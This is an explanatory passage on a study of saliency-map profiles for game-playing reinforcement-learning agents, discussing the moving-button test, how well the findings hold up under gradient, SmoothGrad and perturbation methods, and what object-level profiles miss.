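Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would directly test whether they had memorised their reaches. An agent that had would press the old positions, while one that located the buttons visually would adjust. Training new agents with moving buttons tests instead whether saliency shifts towards the buttons when their positions carry information.

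The moving-button agents scored low and had barely learned the task, so their profiles may not show how a competent agent finds a moving button. Slow learning does not obviously explain the extra saliency, though. Visual saliency grew during training in the fixed-button task, so one would expect a less advanced agent to have less of it.

Beylier and colleagues could compare the moving-button agents with earlier versions of the fixed-button agents that had similar scores. The moving-button agents' scores varied widely, with a reported spread of 12.0 compared with 0.25 for the fixed-button agents. If the better moving-button agents had more saliency on the buttons, that would be stronger evidence that they were using the buttons.

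### Repeating the results with other maps

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that maps from LRP, guided backpropagation and several related methods did not depend on the weights of later layers, a weakness that matters here. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) links this insensitivity to how such methods filter out negative contributions. Its analysis covers the version of LRP that Beylier and colleagues used for most layers in the games, which passes back only positive contributions.

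The Pong profiles do reflect learning to some extent, since they differed with the reward rules, but the differences could come mainly from the convolutional layers. It therefore helps that Beylier and colleagues repeated many of their measurements with other methods:

| Finding | Other methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles differ between algorithms in Breakout and Space Invaders | Gradient, SmoothGrad, perturbation | Repeated |
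| DQN and QR-DQN favour the bricks | Gradient, SmoothGrad, perturbation | Repeated, but SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO |
| The preferred ball depends on the reward rules | Gradient, SmoothGrad, perturbation | Repeated, but less clearly than with LRP |
| Moving buttons draw more saliency | Gradient only | Higher on average, but statistically inconclusive |

The button result is the weakest of these. Beylier and colleagues call the gradient test inconclusive because its p-value was above 0.01. The p-value for LRP was only just below that threshold.

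The amount of saliency on each object varied between methods even when the overall pattern was the same. In custom Pong, LRP put less saliency on the agent's displayed score than the other three methods did. Beylier and colleagues think blurry saliency from the agent's paddle may have spilled onto the score display when the paddle was near the top. A developer looking for cue reliance could mistake this for a sign that the agent uses the score.

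### What a profile leaves out

A researcher has to list the objects before measuring the saliency on each one. In Sonic, a researcher who listed only the player, enemies and platforms would have missed the saliency on the clouds. Treating the background as one more object would show that something in it mattered, but not what. Beylier and colleagues suggest using automatic segmentation, in which software divides an image into objects, to reduce this dependence on hand-made labels.

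Leaving out frames with overlapping objects can exclude the moment when the ball hits the paddle or a brick. Averaging over 50 frames can hide a cue that the agent uses only occasionally, such as a timer that triggers one memorised move.

Finally, a profile has no entry for distances, speeds or other relations between objects, so measuring saliency on the ball and both paddles more precisely would not reveal the Pong shortcut.
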